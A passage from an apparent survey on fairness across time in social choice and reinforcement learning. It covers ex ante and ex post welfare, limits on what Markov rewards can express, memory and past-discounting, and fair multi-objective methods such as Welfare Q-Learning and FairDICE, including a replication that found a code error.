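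However, the AIs could toss the coin first. They would hand over their resources, use a random device that both trust, and then create an AI with only the winner's goal. This gives them the same chances as the toss above, and the new AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. It also has no reason to toss again, since its objective doesn't include the loser's goal. This works because the decision to randomise is made before the new AI exists. If the merged AI has to keep dividing chances between the two goals as new decisions come up, a single toss at the start may not be enough.

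The terms the AIs would agree on needn't be fair either. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war has reason to accept any merger that gives it more than 30 per cent. Even odds are the natural result only if the two are about equally strong.

### Where the plan begins

The usual argument for giving priority to people with poor expectations, rather than poor results, is that it respects ex ante Pareto, and so never makes everyone's expectations worse. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows that this holds for single choices but can fail over a sequence of choices.

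Suppose a decision-maker chooses, after a coin toss, between leaving Ann and Ben with 100 each and an alternative. On heads, the alternative gives Ann 140 and Ben 64. On tails, it gives Ann 64 and Ben 140. The sum of square roots is 20 if both have 100 and 19.83 under the alternative, so a decision-maker who maximizes that sum afresh after the toss will always leave things alone. Before the toss, both people therefore expect 100. They would both expect 102 if the decision-maker were going to choose the alternative each time. Gustafsson proves that a similar case exists for every strictly concave function. Multiplying the expectations gives the same result here, so a couple like Alice and Bob could have this problem too.

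Resolute choice avoids the loss. Before the toss, the plan with expectations of 102 scores 20.20, and a decision-maker who sticks to it never makes everybody's expectations worse. One of Gustafsson's two objections is that, on heads, the decision-maker knows Ben will end up with 64 and still chooses to benefit Ann, who would have had 100 anyway. That seems contrary to giving priority to the worse off. A defender could say that Ben had an equal chance of gaining, but this amounts to caring more about fair chances than about who is badly off now.

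Gustafsson's other objection is that a resolute agent judges every plan from some moment in the past, and it isn't clear which. If the moment is each agent's own first choice, and one agent chooses only if the coin lands heads while another chooses only if it lands tails, both start after the coin has landed and together they reproduce the loss. If it is the beginning of time, the rule depends on everyone's expectations at that point, and it is doubtful that people who might never have existed had any. Garrabrant's couple face a version of this problem. Garrabrant thinks they should choose Atlanta even if they took the job in California without considering a fallback and then lost it, because that is what they would have planned. They then have to keep an agreement they never made, whose terms depend on how far back they imagine making it.

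A plan can also start too early to include everybody with a claim. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case from the philosopher Gerard Vong in which sailors A and B fall into a stormy sea and the ship has only one buoy. B wins a fair lottery for it, but before anyone can throw it, C and D fall in as well. Giving B the buoy would leave C and D with no chance, and there are at least three ways to run a second lottery:

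| Second lottery | Chances in it for A, B, C, D | Overall chances for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| B against the newcomers on equal terms | 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅙, ⅙, ⅓, ⅓ |
| All four on equal terms | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| B against the newcomers with double weight | 0, ½, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

An equal lottery between B and the newcomers rewards people for falling in late. Vong prefers a new lottery among all four. Broome objected that B's earlier win would then count for nothing, and that a sailor could win many lotteries and still drown because he lost the last one. Le Blevennec agrees with Broome and supports the weighted lottery that Broome suggested.

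Vong replies that B has a claim to a rescue rather than to whatever he won. It would be absurd for B to complain if he won a defective buoy and the captain then found a good one and threw him that instead. In Le Blevennec's reversed example, B wins the good buoy but the captain gives it to A, leaving B to struggle back with the defective one. Here B does seem to have a complaint. Starting again and weighting the second lottery both give every sailor the same overall chance, so an objective that scores only overall chances can't explain why one is better. The objective would also have to depend on who had already won.

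### What people do when they can switch

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people keep to a fair plan. Each participant helped divide 20 lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket received a $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, often very unequally, and the participant assigned the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to one family and two to the other, the participant could equalise the families' chances by giving two to the first and eight to the second. Later, the experimenters sometimes revealed that the winning ticket was one of the participant's ten, though not which one, and unexpectedly let the participant reassign them. The computer's tickets could no longer win, so a participant who wanted the families to have equal chances from that point on would assign five to each.

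Across all versions, 702 people took part. In the version where participants had made only advance decisions before the surprise, they revised 68.3 per cent of their choices, mostly to an even split. Across the four main versions, the most common pattern by far, at 44.3 per cent of cases, was to equalise the overall chances at first and then switch to five each. Participants equalised the overall chances and kept to that, as Machina's mother would, in only 17.2 per cent of cases. When the computer gives all ten of its tickets to one family, the most common pattern leaves that family with a 75 per cent chance, the same chance the son would get from a second toss.

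Most participants weren't choosing at random between options they thought equally good. In a separate test, the experimenters offered to increase the prize if participants moved all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants refused an extra 10 cents in 75 per cent of cases and an extra $5 in 47 per cent.

If people regard switching as a lapse, they should want to prevent it. In a version with 72 participants, who had already had the chance to see themselves switch, the experimenters offered to rule out revisions. Participants chose to rule them out 40.6 per cent of the time and to keep them 30.2 per cent of the time, and otherwise said they didn't mind. The demand for commitment came mainly from participants who had never revised. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018), the working-paper version, reports that they chose commitment more than 65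 per cent of the time, perhaps to save themselves the trouble of confirming their choices. Those who had switched at both opportunities, from equal overall chances to an even split, chose it only 17 per cent of the time and asked to keep the option of revising more than half the time.

The experimenters also asked 46 people, before the draw, what they would want if one of their tickets won. An even split would plainly spoil the equal chances they had just created, but 57 per cent of the instructions called for one, and only 16 per cent kept the overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people apply a simple rule, which is to treat equally deserving people equally with whatever is still undecided, rather than trying and failing to keep to a plan. They see no conflict when the rule gives different answers at different times. Many said their reasons for revising were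 the same as before.

These were mostly small decisions about strangers' money, and the results can't show whether the rule is a good one. But they do mean that anyone who builds an objective from people's judgements of fairness will get different answers before and after the draw. Andreoni and colleagues expect the same shift in politics. Voters might think it fair that everyone has the chance to buy reasonably priced health insurance while well, and later think it unfair that people who declined and fell ill can't afford cover. If insurers then have to accept those people at the ordinary price, healthy people have less reason to buy insurance.

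## Fairness over time: what a reward paid at each step can express

A hospital that honours a coin toss has to take the past into account, and so does anyone who takes turns. This is difficult in reinforcement learning because the usual objective, a Markov reward, depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a program gives one hour on a shared computer each day to either Ann or Ben, who need it equally. Nothing else changes from day to day, so the program is always in the same state and has two possible actions. A Markov reward consists of two numbers, one for serving Ann and one for serving Ben. If one number is higher, the best policy is to serve that person every day. If the numbers are equal, every schedule earns the same return, whether the program alternates or serves Ann forever. After Ann has had nine hours in a row, most people would say that the tenth should go to Ben,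 but the reward for serving Ann is the same as on the first day.

### One reward for several parties

Skalse and Abate prove a general result about such cases. Suppose each of k parties has its own Markov reward, R₁ to Rₖ, and let J₁ to Jₖ be their expected returns under a policy. Now suppose somebody ranks all policies by looking only at these expected returns. If any single Markov reward produces the same ranking in the same environment, then some fixed weighted sum of the parties' rewards also produces it:

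R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and the weights are fixed. This reward ranks policies by w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ. A Markov reward can therefore reproduce a ranking based on several parties' expected returns only if that ranking uses a weighted sum of those returns with fixed weights.

The proof uses a policy's visit frequencies, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. *FairDICE* (2025), a paper on training fair agents from recorded data, gives the formula for a policy's expected return in these terms:

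J = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

where d(s, a) is the visit frequency and r(s, a) is the reward. Each party's expected return is therefore a linear function of the frequencies, and so is the expected return from any single reward that might replace the parties' rewards. If the single return depends on the frequencies only through J₁ to Jₖ, it has to be a linear combination of them.

This is Harsanyi's theorem in a new setting, with runs of the program as the outcomes and the parties' returns as their utilities. Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof because the version of Harsanyi's theorem they discuss assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. A program may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those runs. Their theorem has no Pareto condition, so a weight may be zero or negative.

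Therefore, no Markov reward reproduces the maximin ranking of expected returns, except in special cases. Skalse and Abate name one exception, in which the same party is worst off under every policy, so only that party's reward matters. Their corollary omits another exception, in which Ben's return is always twice Ann's. Ann is then worse off when the returns are positive and Ben is worse off when they are negative, but Ann's reward alone still ranks every policy as maximin does.

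A similar corollary covers a rule that ranks policies by how many parties reach a minimum expected return. No Markov reward can reproduce this ranking if at least one party is above its minimum under some policies and below it under others. The obstacle therefore also affects minimum standards that an official could check one person at a time, even though these don't compare parties.

The theorem is about ranking all policies, so a Markov reward may still rank the right policy first. Suppose Ann and Ben could also use the computer together, and each would get 0.6 of the benefit of an hour alone. If the reward were their total benefit, sharing every day would be the only best policy, and it is also best under maximin. But the same reward would rank serving Ann every day equal to tossing a coin each day, while maximin ranks the coin toss higher.

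The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, including its states. If engineers add a record of the past to the state, they create a different environment where a Markov reward can express more.

### When to judge fairness

Alamdari and colleagues call fairness non-Markovian when it depends on the history rather than just the current step. They distinguish several versions by when someone checks how the parties are doing. Long-term fairness involves a single check at the end of the history. Periodic fairness combines checks made at regular intervals, and anytime fairness requires a check after every step. Bounded fairness requires a check when some condition holds, for example after every million doses of a vaccine.

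In their vaccine example, countries A and B each receive 40,000 doses over four months, either in two blocks or in equal monthly shares. The table below adds two more plans. Each plan's score is the smaller of the two countries' running totals at each check, summed over all checks. All figures are in thousands of doses.

| Plan | Running totals for A and B after each month | End only | Every two months | Every month |
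|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for two months, then B | 20/0, 40/0, 40/20, 40/40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| A and B in alternate months | 20/0, 20/20, 40/20, 40/40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Equal shares every month | 10/10, 20/20, 30/30, 40/40 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Everything to A | 20/0, 40/0, 60/0, 80/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Long-term fairness treats the first three plans as equally good. Checking every two months reveals the delay in the first plan but doesn't distinguish alternating from equal shares, because the countries are level at both checks. Monthly checks distinguish all four plans. Running totals also distinguish the alternating plan from sending everything to A, whereas scoring each month's deliveries separately gave both a 0.

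The smaller total still doesn't show which country is behind. The monthly scores add up to 80 whether the shipments go to A, B, A and B or to A, B, B and A. But A is ahead after both the first and third months in the first order, while each country is ahead once in the second. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a measure that captures this difference. At every check, it subtracts the average from each country's running total, and it adds up the results for each country. It then squares the two sums and adds the squares, with a lower total being fairer. For A, B, A, B, the sums are 20 and −20, so the squares total 800. For A, B, B, A, both sums are 0.

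The timing of deliveries also mattered in practice. COVAX, the international programme that allocated Covid vaccines, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input.

### Putting memory in the state

A program whose state contains only this month's shipment can't calculate any of these scores. If the state also contains both countries' running totals, engineers can use the smaller total as an ordinary reward, because it is then a function of the state. Checks every two months also require a counter that shows whether a check is due. Alamdari and colleagues prove that standard learning methods then apply if the overall score is a sum over time.

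What a reward can express depends on what the memory contains. Suppose the computer-sharing program stores only who had the last hour, and earns 1 point for serving the other user and 0 for serving the same one again. Alternating earns the most, but the reward can rank an unequal policy above an equal one. Repeating the pattern Ann, Ann, Ben gives Ann twice as many hours as Ben and earns an average of two thirds of a point a day, while repeating Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben gives them equal hours and earns only half a point a day.

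Alamdari and colleagues also prove that a finite memory can track a measure of how well the parties are doing if and only if the measure has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states can work out the current value by reading the history step by step. Running totals don't meet this condition if the process can go on forever, because they can grow without limit. In practice every run ends, so a program can store the totals.

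A reward may need memory of earlier steps even when there is only one party. Suppose a prioritarian rule values Ann's hours at the square root of their total. Her first hour adds 1, her second 0.41 and her third 0.32, so the right reward for an hour depends on how many she has already had. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories identically and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. In general, therefore, no Markov reward can express the square root or logarithm of another Markov reward's return. They note that this can be possible in an environment where each state can arise in only one way. Including the entire history in the state creates such an environment.

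### Letting the past fade

Ashwin Kumar and William Yeoh, in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that stays small however long the process lasts. Before adding each new benefit to a party's total, the program multiplies the old total by a factor γ below 1:

new total = γ × old total + new benefit

If each party can gain at most 1 unit per step, an undiscounted total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted total never exceeds 100. For ten parties and totals rounded to whole units, discounting reduces the number of possible memories from about 10⁴⁰ to about 10²⁰, which is still enormous but no longer grows with the length of the run. A benefit loses half its weight after about 69 steps with γ = 0.99, and after about 7 steps with γ = 0.9.

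Kumar and Yeoh also defend forgetting as fair. Suppose Alice uses a service alone for ten rounds, gaining 1 unit each time, and then Bob joins. A program that counts all past gains in full and serves whoever has the smaller total will serve only Bob for the next ten rounds, although Alice took nothing from him. With γ = 0.9, Bob catches up after five rounds. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research in which people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily.

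Those findings show how people judge, but not that their judgements are right. If the program discounts past rounds, ten rounds in which it wrongly refused to serve Bob lose weight as quickly as ten rounds before he arrived. Kumar and Yeoh accept that a complete record is especially relevant in areas such as healthcare and education funding, where addressing old disparities is crucial.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the proposal in a simulation where ten parties compete for two resources at every step. Two parties always gain between 0.8 and 1 from a resource, while the other eight gain anything from 0 to 1, so a program that ignores the past tends to favour the same two. They trained programs with different memories on runs of 100 to 10,000 steps, repeating each condition ten times. The reward weighted the change in the welfare of the remembered totals at 0.9 and the benefit in the current step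 at 0.1. They then measured inequality using everyone's full, undiscounted totals.

Programs with full memory did well on runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they distributed benefits no more fairly than programs with no memory. Programs that discounted the past at a suitable rate kept inequality low throughout. A discount factor of γ = 0.9 was enough when the reward used Nash welfare, but maximin needed a longer memory, with γ = 0.99. Under maximin, the reward changes only when the worst-off party's total changes, so the program gets feedback less often.

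The comparison shows that complete memory can make a fair policy hard to learn, although it doesn't make the policy impossible to express. Each program trained for a million steps, or only 100 complete runs of 10,000 steps. Some of the less successful programs seemed to be catching up when training ended.

### What memory cannot repair

Suppose a designer can give any score f(h) to any complete history h, with unlimited memory. The score of a policy is then

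J = Σ P(h) f(h)

where P(h) is the probability that the policy produces h. The score is linear in these probabilities. If the program tosses a fair coin on the first morning and then follows one of two policies throughout, each history's probability is the average of its probabilities under the two policies. The toss therefore scores exactly the average of the two policies' scores and can't score higher than both.

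A strictly concave function of the parties' expected returns, such as the sum of their square roots, can rank two policies equally even when the expected returns differ from one policy to the other. The function then ranks a coin toss between the two policies above either one, because the toss gives each party the average of its two expected returns and the function is strictly concave. Any score on histories that ranks the two policies equally must also rank the toss equal to them, so no such score can reproduce the function's ranking.

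Four ways of allocating ten daily hours show what each kind of objective can register:

| Policy | Expected hours for (Ann, Ben) | Sum of expected hours | Sum of square roots of expected hours | Expected smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets every hour | (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 | 0 |
| One toss, and the winner gets every hour | (5, 5) | 10 | 4.47 | 0 |
| A new toss every day | (5, 5) | 10 | 4.47 | 3.77 |
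| One toss for the first day, then alternate | (5, 5) | 10 | 4.47 | 5 |

The last column uses an ex post rule, which a reward with memory can represent. This rule ranks alternating above daily tosses, which split the hours evenly only about a quarter of the time. But it ranks a single fair toss for all ten hours no higher than giving them all to Ann. The sum of square roots of expected hours, an ex ante rule, ranks the single toss above giving Ann every hour, but it ranks the single toss, daily tosses and alternating equally. Alamdari and colleagues define a policy's fairness as the expected fairness of its histories, so their scores are also ex post.

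A designer can avoid the linearity argument by recording the toss in the history and adding a reward for it. This works the same way as writing "after a fair toss" into the description of the outcome, and it has the same drawbacks.

### Why fixed weights produce ties

Choosing weights for Ann and Ben cannot make an even division of hours better than every other policy. Equal weights only make it tie with giving every hour to Ann. The paperclip and staple AIs had the same problem when they considered merging.

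The same problem arises when the users benefit unequally. Suppose an hour is worth half as much to Ben as to Ann. The maximin policy serves Ann a third of the time, which gives each user an expected benefit of 3.33. If Ann's weight is 1, this policy is optimal only when Ben's weight is exactly 2, and even then it ties with every other division. If Ben's weight is 1.9, the only optimal policy is to serve Ann every day, and if it is 2.1, the only one is to serve Ben every day.

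The reason is again linearity. If a fair policy's expected returns are a mixture of two unfair policies' expected returns, its weighted score is the same mixture of their scores. It can't score higher than both, and if it has the highest possible score, so do they. Fixed weights can give the fair policy a higher score than both only when its returns aren't such a mixture, as when Ann and Ben each gain 0.6 from sharing the computer.

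*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that an agent with several objectives can randomise to achieve combinations of returns that no deterministic policy reaches. When there is only one objective, randomising can't beat the best deterministic policy, provided that a best one exists. The randomisation need only depend on the current state, so a daily coin toss can give both users an expected five hours without any memory of earlier days.

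Siddique and colleagues point out that a learning method based on weighted sums does not explicitly guarantee fairness and may prioritise dominant objectives. *FairDICE* instead maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the parties' expected returns, an objective that ranks a daily coin toss above serving only Ann.

### Objectives beyond a single reward

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of writing an objective. One way is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. They settle this question for all 289 ordered pairs. The kinds most relevant to fairness are the following:

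| Objective | How it scores a policy | What it can express for Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected total of rewards for states and actions | hours added up with fixed weights |
| Reward machine | the same, but rewards can also depend on a finite memory | taking turns |
| Function of histories | expected score of the complete history | the expected smaller total |
| Function of expected returns | a formula applied after averaging | equal expected hours |
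| Regularised reward | rewards plus a term for the odds of each action | a bonus for even odds |
| Function of the distribution of histories | a formula applied to all the histories and their probabilities | equal chances and equal results together |

A central distinction is whether a formula is applied to each history before averaging or to the average afterwards. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting an event to have at least a 50 per cent chance while being indifferent to any further increase. A function of one expected return can express this by scoring 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. A function of histories can't, because if it rewards the event at all, its average keeps rising as the chance increases to 100 per cent. A designer who wants Ben to have at least an even chance, but doesn't want to favour him beyond that, would have the same problem with a function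 of histories.

A regularised reward can make a fair toss the single best policy by adding a bonus for even odds, like the one in the formula for the car. But the formalism applies the same bonus in every state, so the program would also earn it for tossing coins when nobody's chances depended on the toss.

Some of the comparisons depend on technicalities. For example, applying a formula to a single return is as expressive as scoring whole histories by any rule. The proof uses rewards that give every possible history a different return, so the history can be recovered from the return. A computer that stores numbers with limited precision couldn't do this reliably. Similarly, a function of expected returns can be as expressive as a function of the distribution of histories, but it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state.

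That second equivalence also assumes that policies depend only on the current state, and it can fail when they also depend on the past. Tossing a coin every day and alternating after a single toss give each user the same chance on each day, so the two policies have the same visit frequencies and the same expected returns under every Markov reward. Only an objective that depends on how one day's result relates to the next can assign them different values.

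Fairness may also depend on what remains possible. Suppose Ann must never be able to book so far ahead that Ben can no longer get an hour. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal and prove that, in any one environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies the same way the requirement does. But the designer would have to work out in which states Ben can no longer get an hour, and a different booking system might need a different reward. A single reward works in every environment only if the requirement doesn't really depend on the environment.

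Whether to use an objective more expressive than a function of histories depends partly on whether one accepts the independence axiom. Subramani and colleagues show that if only finitely many histories are possible, any ranking of their distributions that a function of histories can't represent violates either independence or continuity, the rule against sudden jumps. They remark that someone who accepts both axioms might wonder whether a more expressive objective adds much. Anyone who agrees with Diamond about the kidney rejects independence, and so has a reason to use one.

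More expressive objectives may also be harder to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those at the top of their ordering is tractable in general. Skalse and Abate are more hopeful about smooth functions of expected returns, because a training algorithm can calculate how a small change to the policy would affect the function's value and adjust the policy to increase it.

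## Training agents to maximise a welfare function

Engineers have trained agents on several objectives of this kind. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) explains the need for them with a story about a delivery company whose agent earns a reward for every completed delivery. Total deliveries rise, but service to some places gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for those places, the agent neglects others.

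Welfare-based training doesn't fix the price of each delivery in advance. A typical agent repeats four steps:

1. It takes an action and receives a list of rewards, one for each user.
2. It adds these rewards to a running total for each user.
3. It updates its estimate of how much each user will receive in future after each possible action.
4. It adds the running totals to the estimates, applies a welfare function to the results, and chooses the action with the highest score.

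Siddique and colleagues illustrate the last step with Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off one. The first user has received 10 so far and the second has received nothing. One action would give the second user 10, and another would give both users 5. If the agent counted only future rewards, it would score the first action at 2 and the second at 5. If it also counted past rewards, the first action would lead to (10, 10), which scores 10, and the second to (15, 5), which scores 7.

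### Scoring each run or the average over runs

An agent's results usually vary from run to run, so its designer has to decide when to apply the welfare function. If G is the list of users' returns in one run and W is the welfare function, the two possible targets are

expected welfare = E[W(G)]

welfare of expected returns = W(E[G])

Maximising expected welfare is an ex post rule, while maximising the welfare of expected returns is an ex ante rule. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare. They compare a policy that gives everything to one of two users, chosen with equal probability, with a policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The first policy has the higher Nash welfare if we average the returns before multiplying them. But its Nash welfare is zero in every run because one user gets nothing, and Fan and colleagues don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair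 in every run.

By contrast, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that expected welfare can't ensure fairness because the welfare function is non-linear, and that properly guaranteeing fair treatment requires maximising the welfare of expected returns.

Non-linearity explains why the two targets can differ, but not which is fairer. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben receive either a steady (3, 1) or, at even odds, (4, 0) or (0, 4). With Gini weights, expected welfare is higher under the steady policy, which leaves Ben behind in every run. This supports Siddique and colleagues' complaint. The welfare of expected returns is higher under the random policy, but in every run of that policy someone is further behind than Ben would have been under the steady one. This measure reflects a standing bias against one user, but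 not whether any particular run turns out equal.

The word "guarantee" fits expected welfare at least as well. Fan and colleagues note that, for a concave welfare function, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns. A policy with an expected welfare of 17 therefore scores at least 17 on both measures, while one whose expected returns have a welfare of 17 may produce much lower welfare in every run.

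The better target depends on whether the same people take part in many runs. If Ann and Ben use the same service in thousands of runs, their average returns are close to what they will actually receive, and the random policy treats them equally. If each run happens once, or involves different people, Ben can't make up a loss in a later run, so the random policy gives him only an equal chance.

### How far the targets diverge

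*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which two people live 2 kilometres apart and share one facility. If a planner builds it at one of their homes, chosen at random, each person's expected travel distance is 1 kilometre. If the planner builds it halfway between them, each person travels exactly 1 kilometre. The largest expected distance is the same under both plans, but the largest actual distance is twice as long under the random one.

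The two targets also differ in how much an agent loses by not knowing the future. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies a decision-maker who has one unit of a resource to divide among n people, who arrive one at a time. The decision-maker knows the probabilities in advance but learns how much each person would benefit only when that person arrives, and can't take back what earlier people received. The paper compares this decision-maker with a "prophet" who knows everyone's benefit from the start, using a family of welfare functions that runs from the average, through Nash welfare, to maximin.

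| Welfare function | Guaranteed share of the prophet's score, ex ante | Guaranteed share of the prophet's score, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Between average and Nash | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
| Nash | 1/2 | 1 |
| Beyond Nash, up to maximin | 1/2 | 1/n |

Nash welfare is an exception because equal shares maximise it whatever each person's benefit per unit is. Each person's return is their share multiplied by that benefit, so the product of the returns is the product of the shares times the product of the benefits. The decision-maker therefore doesn't need to predict the benefits. For functions that give more priority to the worst off, the difference between the ex ante and ex post targets grows with the number of people. With ten people, the decision-maker can secure half of the prophet's score ex ante but only a tenth ex post, which equal shares would achieve anyway.

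Dütting and colleagues compare each target with the best a prophet could do on that same target, so these fractions don't show that ex ante policies produce more welfare. The ex ante guarantee also assumes the decision-maker knows the probabilities. If it has only a finite number of past examples to learn from, as a learning agent usually does, the guarantee for functions beyond Nash falls to 1/n as well. These are worst cases, and ordinary problems may be much easier.

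Fan and colleagues find a similar difference in computing time between maximising expected Nash welfare and maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns. In their example, an agent hands out indivisible items one by one to users who value them differently. Even with no randomness in the environment, finding a policy whose expected Nash welfare is within a certain factor of the best possible is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Efficient methods do exist for the Nash welfare of expected returns. Under that objective, an even chance of an item counts the same as half the item, so the agent can in effect divide the items.

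### Learning to maximise Nash welfare

Since an exact solution is out of reach, Fan and colleagues adapt Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each state and action. In their version, called Welfare Q-Learning, each entry is a list with one estimate per user. After taking action a in state s and receiving the rewards r, the agent looks at the next state s′ and finds the action a* whose list has the highest welfare. It then updates the old entry:

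Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here η controls how quickly the agent learns and γ discounts later rewards. Fan and colleagues prove that the values in the table converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

The method is designed to maximise expected welfare, but it doesn't quite do so, because the entries in the table are averages. In effect, the agent evaluates welfare using the rewards each party has actually received so far and the average rewards each can expect in future. Suppose one action leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) at even odds, and another leads to (0.49, 0.49) for certain. The table lists the first as (0.5, 0.5), so the agent chooses it, even though its Nash welfare is zero in every run.

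Fan and colleagues tested the method in two simulated grids. In one, a taxi carries passengers on several routes, one passenger at a time, and each route counts as a user. In the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords, and each resource counts as a user. They compared the method with three alternatives: the best fixed weighted sum a search could find, an agent that ignored the running totals, and an agent that rotated between the best policies for each user.

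Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare in both grids, averaged over 50 runs. In the taxi grid, its total reward was second to that of the weighted sum, which had the lowest Nash welfare because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. Rotation did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning with the taxi but worse at gathering, where an agent looking only for gold passes by nearby gems.

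The resource grid also shows a practical advantage of multiplying users' returns rather than adding them. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords, so the experimenters increased the reward for a sword to 50. The agent then gathered swords and ignored gems, much like the delivery company's agent. The Nash agent gathered about the same mixture before and after the change, because multiplying one user's returns by a constant multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

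### Training on Gini welfare

In 2020, Umer Siddique, Paul Weng and Matthieu Zimmer trained deep neural networks to maximise generalized Gini welfare. That method produces one policy for one set of weights. In their 2026 work on fair Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues instead train a single network that takes the weights as an input. They draw new weights at random during training so that users can choose the weights afterwards.

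The network estimates a list of future returns for each action, as in Welfare Q-Learning, but the program selects the next action using a Gini score instead of the Nash score. The first of three versions uses only the current state, the second adds each user's running total, and the third also chooses actions at random according to learned probabilities. All three aim to maximise the welfare of expected returns.

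Siddique and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest Gini score also maximises some weighted sum with fixed weights. This is compatible with the earlier finding that fixed weights can at best make an even division of computer time tie with uneven ones, because the Gini score breaks the tie in favour of the even division.

They tested the three versions on managing populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, choosing advertisements for seven products, and gathering gold, gems and stones. The baselines were three methods that learn many trade-offs between goals but are not designed for fairness. Besides total reward and the Gini score, they measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the users' returns divided by their average.

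The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tests. The version with random choices usually did best, and in the gathering test it also collected the most in total, so fairness didn't require a smaller total there. But it had a higher coefficient of variation than the other two versions because it collected much more of the most plentiful resource. Two of the baselines had low variation in the same test but gathered little of anything, so a measure of inequality alone would have scored them well for levelling down.

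The freedom to choose weights is limited because Gini weights aren't tied to particular users, so they can't express a preference for otters over abalone. Siddique and colleagues demonstrate their method's flexibility with weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The first and last pairs are identical once put in decreasing order, as Gini welfare requires, and the middle pair gives half the total.

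### Learning from records

Agents that learn by trial and error can harm people while they learn. The method in *FairDICE* instead learns only from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. It maximises a concave function of each user's expected return, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. The penalty discourages the agent from relying on actions for which there is little data.

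The method learns a weight for each user during training. For Nash welfare, the right weight is 1 divided by the user's expected return, so a user who receives half as much counts twice as much. The weights and the policy depend on each other, so the training program adjusts them together. It also scores each recorded action by how much it contributes to the weighted total, then trains the agent to imitate high-scoring actions more closely than low-scoring ones.

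The appendix to *FairDICE* works through a case with one decision and two actions, which give two users returns of (1, 4) and (3, 1). If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the expected returns are 3 − 2p and 1 + 3p. Their product is highest when p = 7/12, which gives about (1.83, 2.75). The corresponding weights on the users' returns are 0.545 and 0.364. With those weights fixed, however, both actions score 2, so every policy is optimal, not only the fair one.

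The penalty removes this tie. If the records contain the first action 70 per cent of the time, the best penalised policy uses it 66 per cent of the time, and a fixed weighted sum with the same penalty has that policy as its only optimum. Fixed weights can therefore select a mixed policy if something else in the objective makes mixtures better than extremes, but the mixture then depends partly on what the agent's predecessors did.

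In one test, an agent moves through four rooms containing three goals, each of which counts as a user. The records came from 300 runs of a random policy. The experimenters measured equality with Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal and falls to 1/3 when one of the three users gets everything.

| Policy | Total reward | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy in the records | 0.024 | 0.710 |
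| Trained on total reward | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Trained on Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

Near-perfect equality reduced the total reward by about 5 per cent. *FairDICE* also reports results on a benchmark of simulated robots, where the goals are to move fast, save energy and, in one task, jump high. Its Nash welfare matched or exceeded the best that three other methods achieved after a search over many weights.

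Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, repeated these experiments. Using the original code for the four rooms, they confirmed that the agent reaches all three goals about equally often and does better in total than the random policy. They also confirmed that giving stronger priority to the worse off makes returns more equal but usually lowers the total somewhat.

A programming error invalidated the robot results. The program should have multiplied each recorded action's score by the term for imitating that action. Because two arrays had mismatched shapes, it instead multiplied every score by every term and added up the results, which gave all actions the same weight. The robots had therefore learned only to copy the records, and the welfare function had no influence on what they learned. The original researchers confirmed the error.

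Copying the records still produced high Nash welfare. Adema and colleagues suspect that the policies behind the records behaved much alike and were already reasonably balanced. A high welfare score therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned to be fair unless it is higher than the score of an agent that just imitates the same records. The corrected program clearly beat imitation on one set of records, from a robot called HalfCheetah. On most others it did about as well or worse, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. Finding a good strength meant running the agent in its environment, which learning from records is supposed to avoid.

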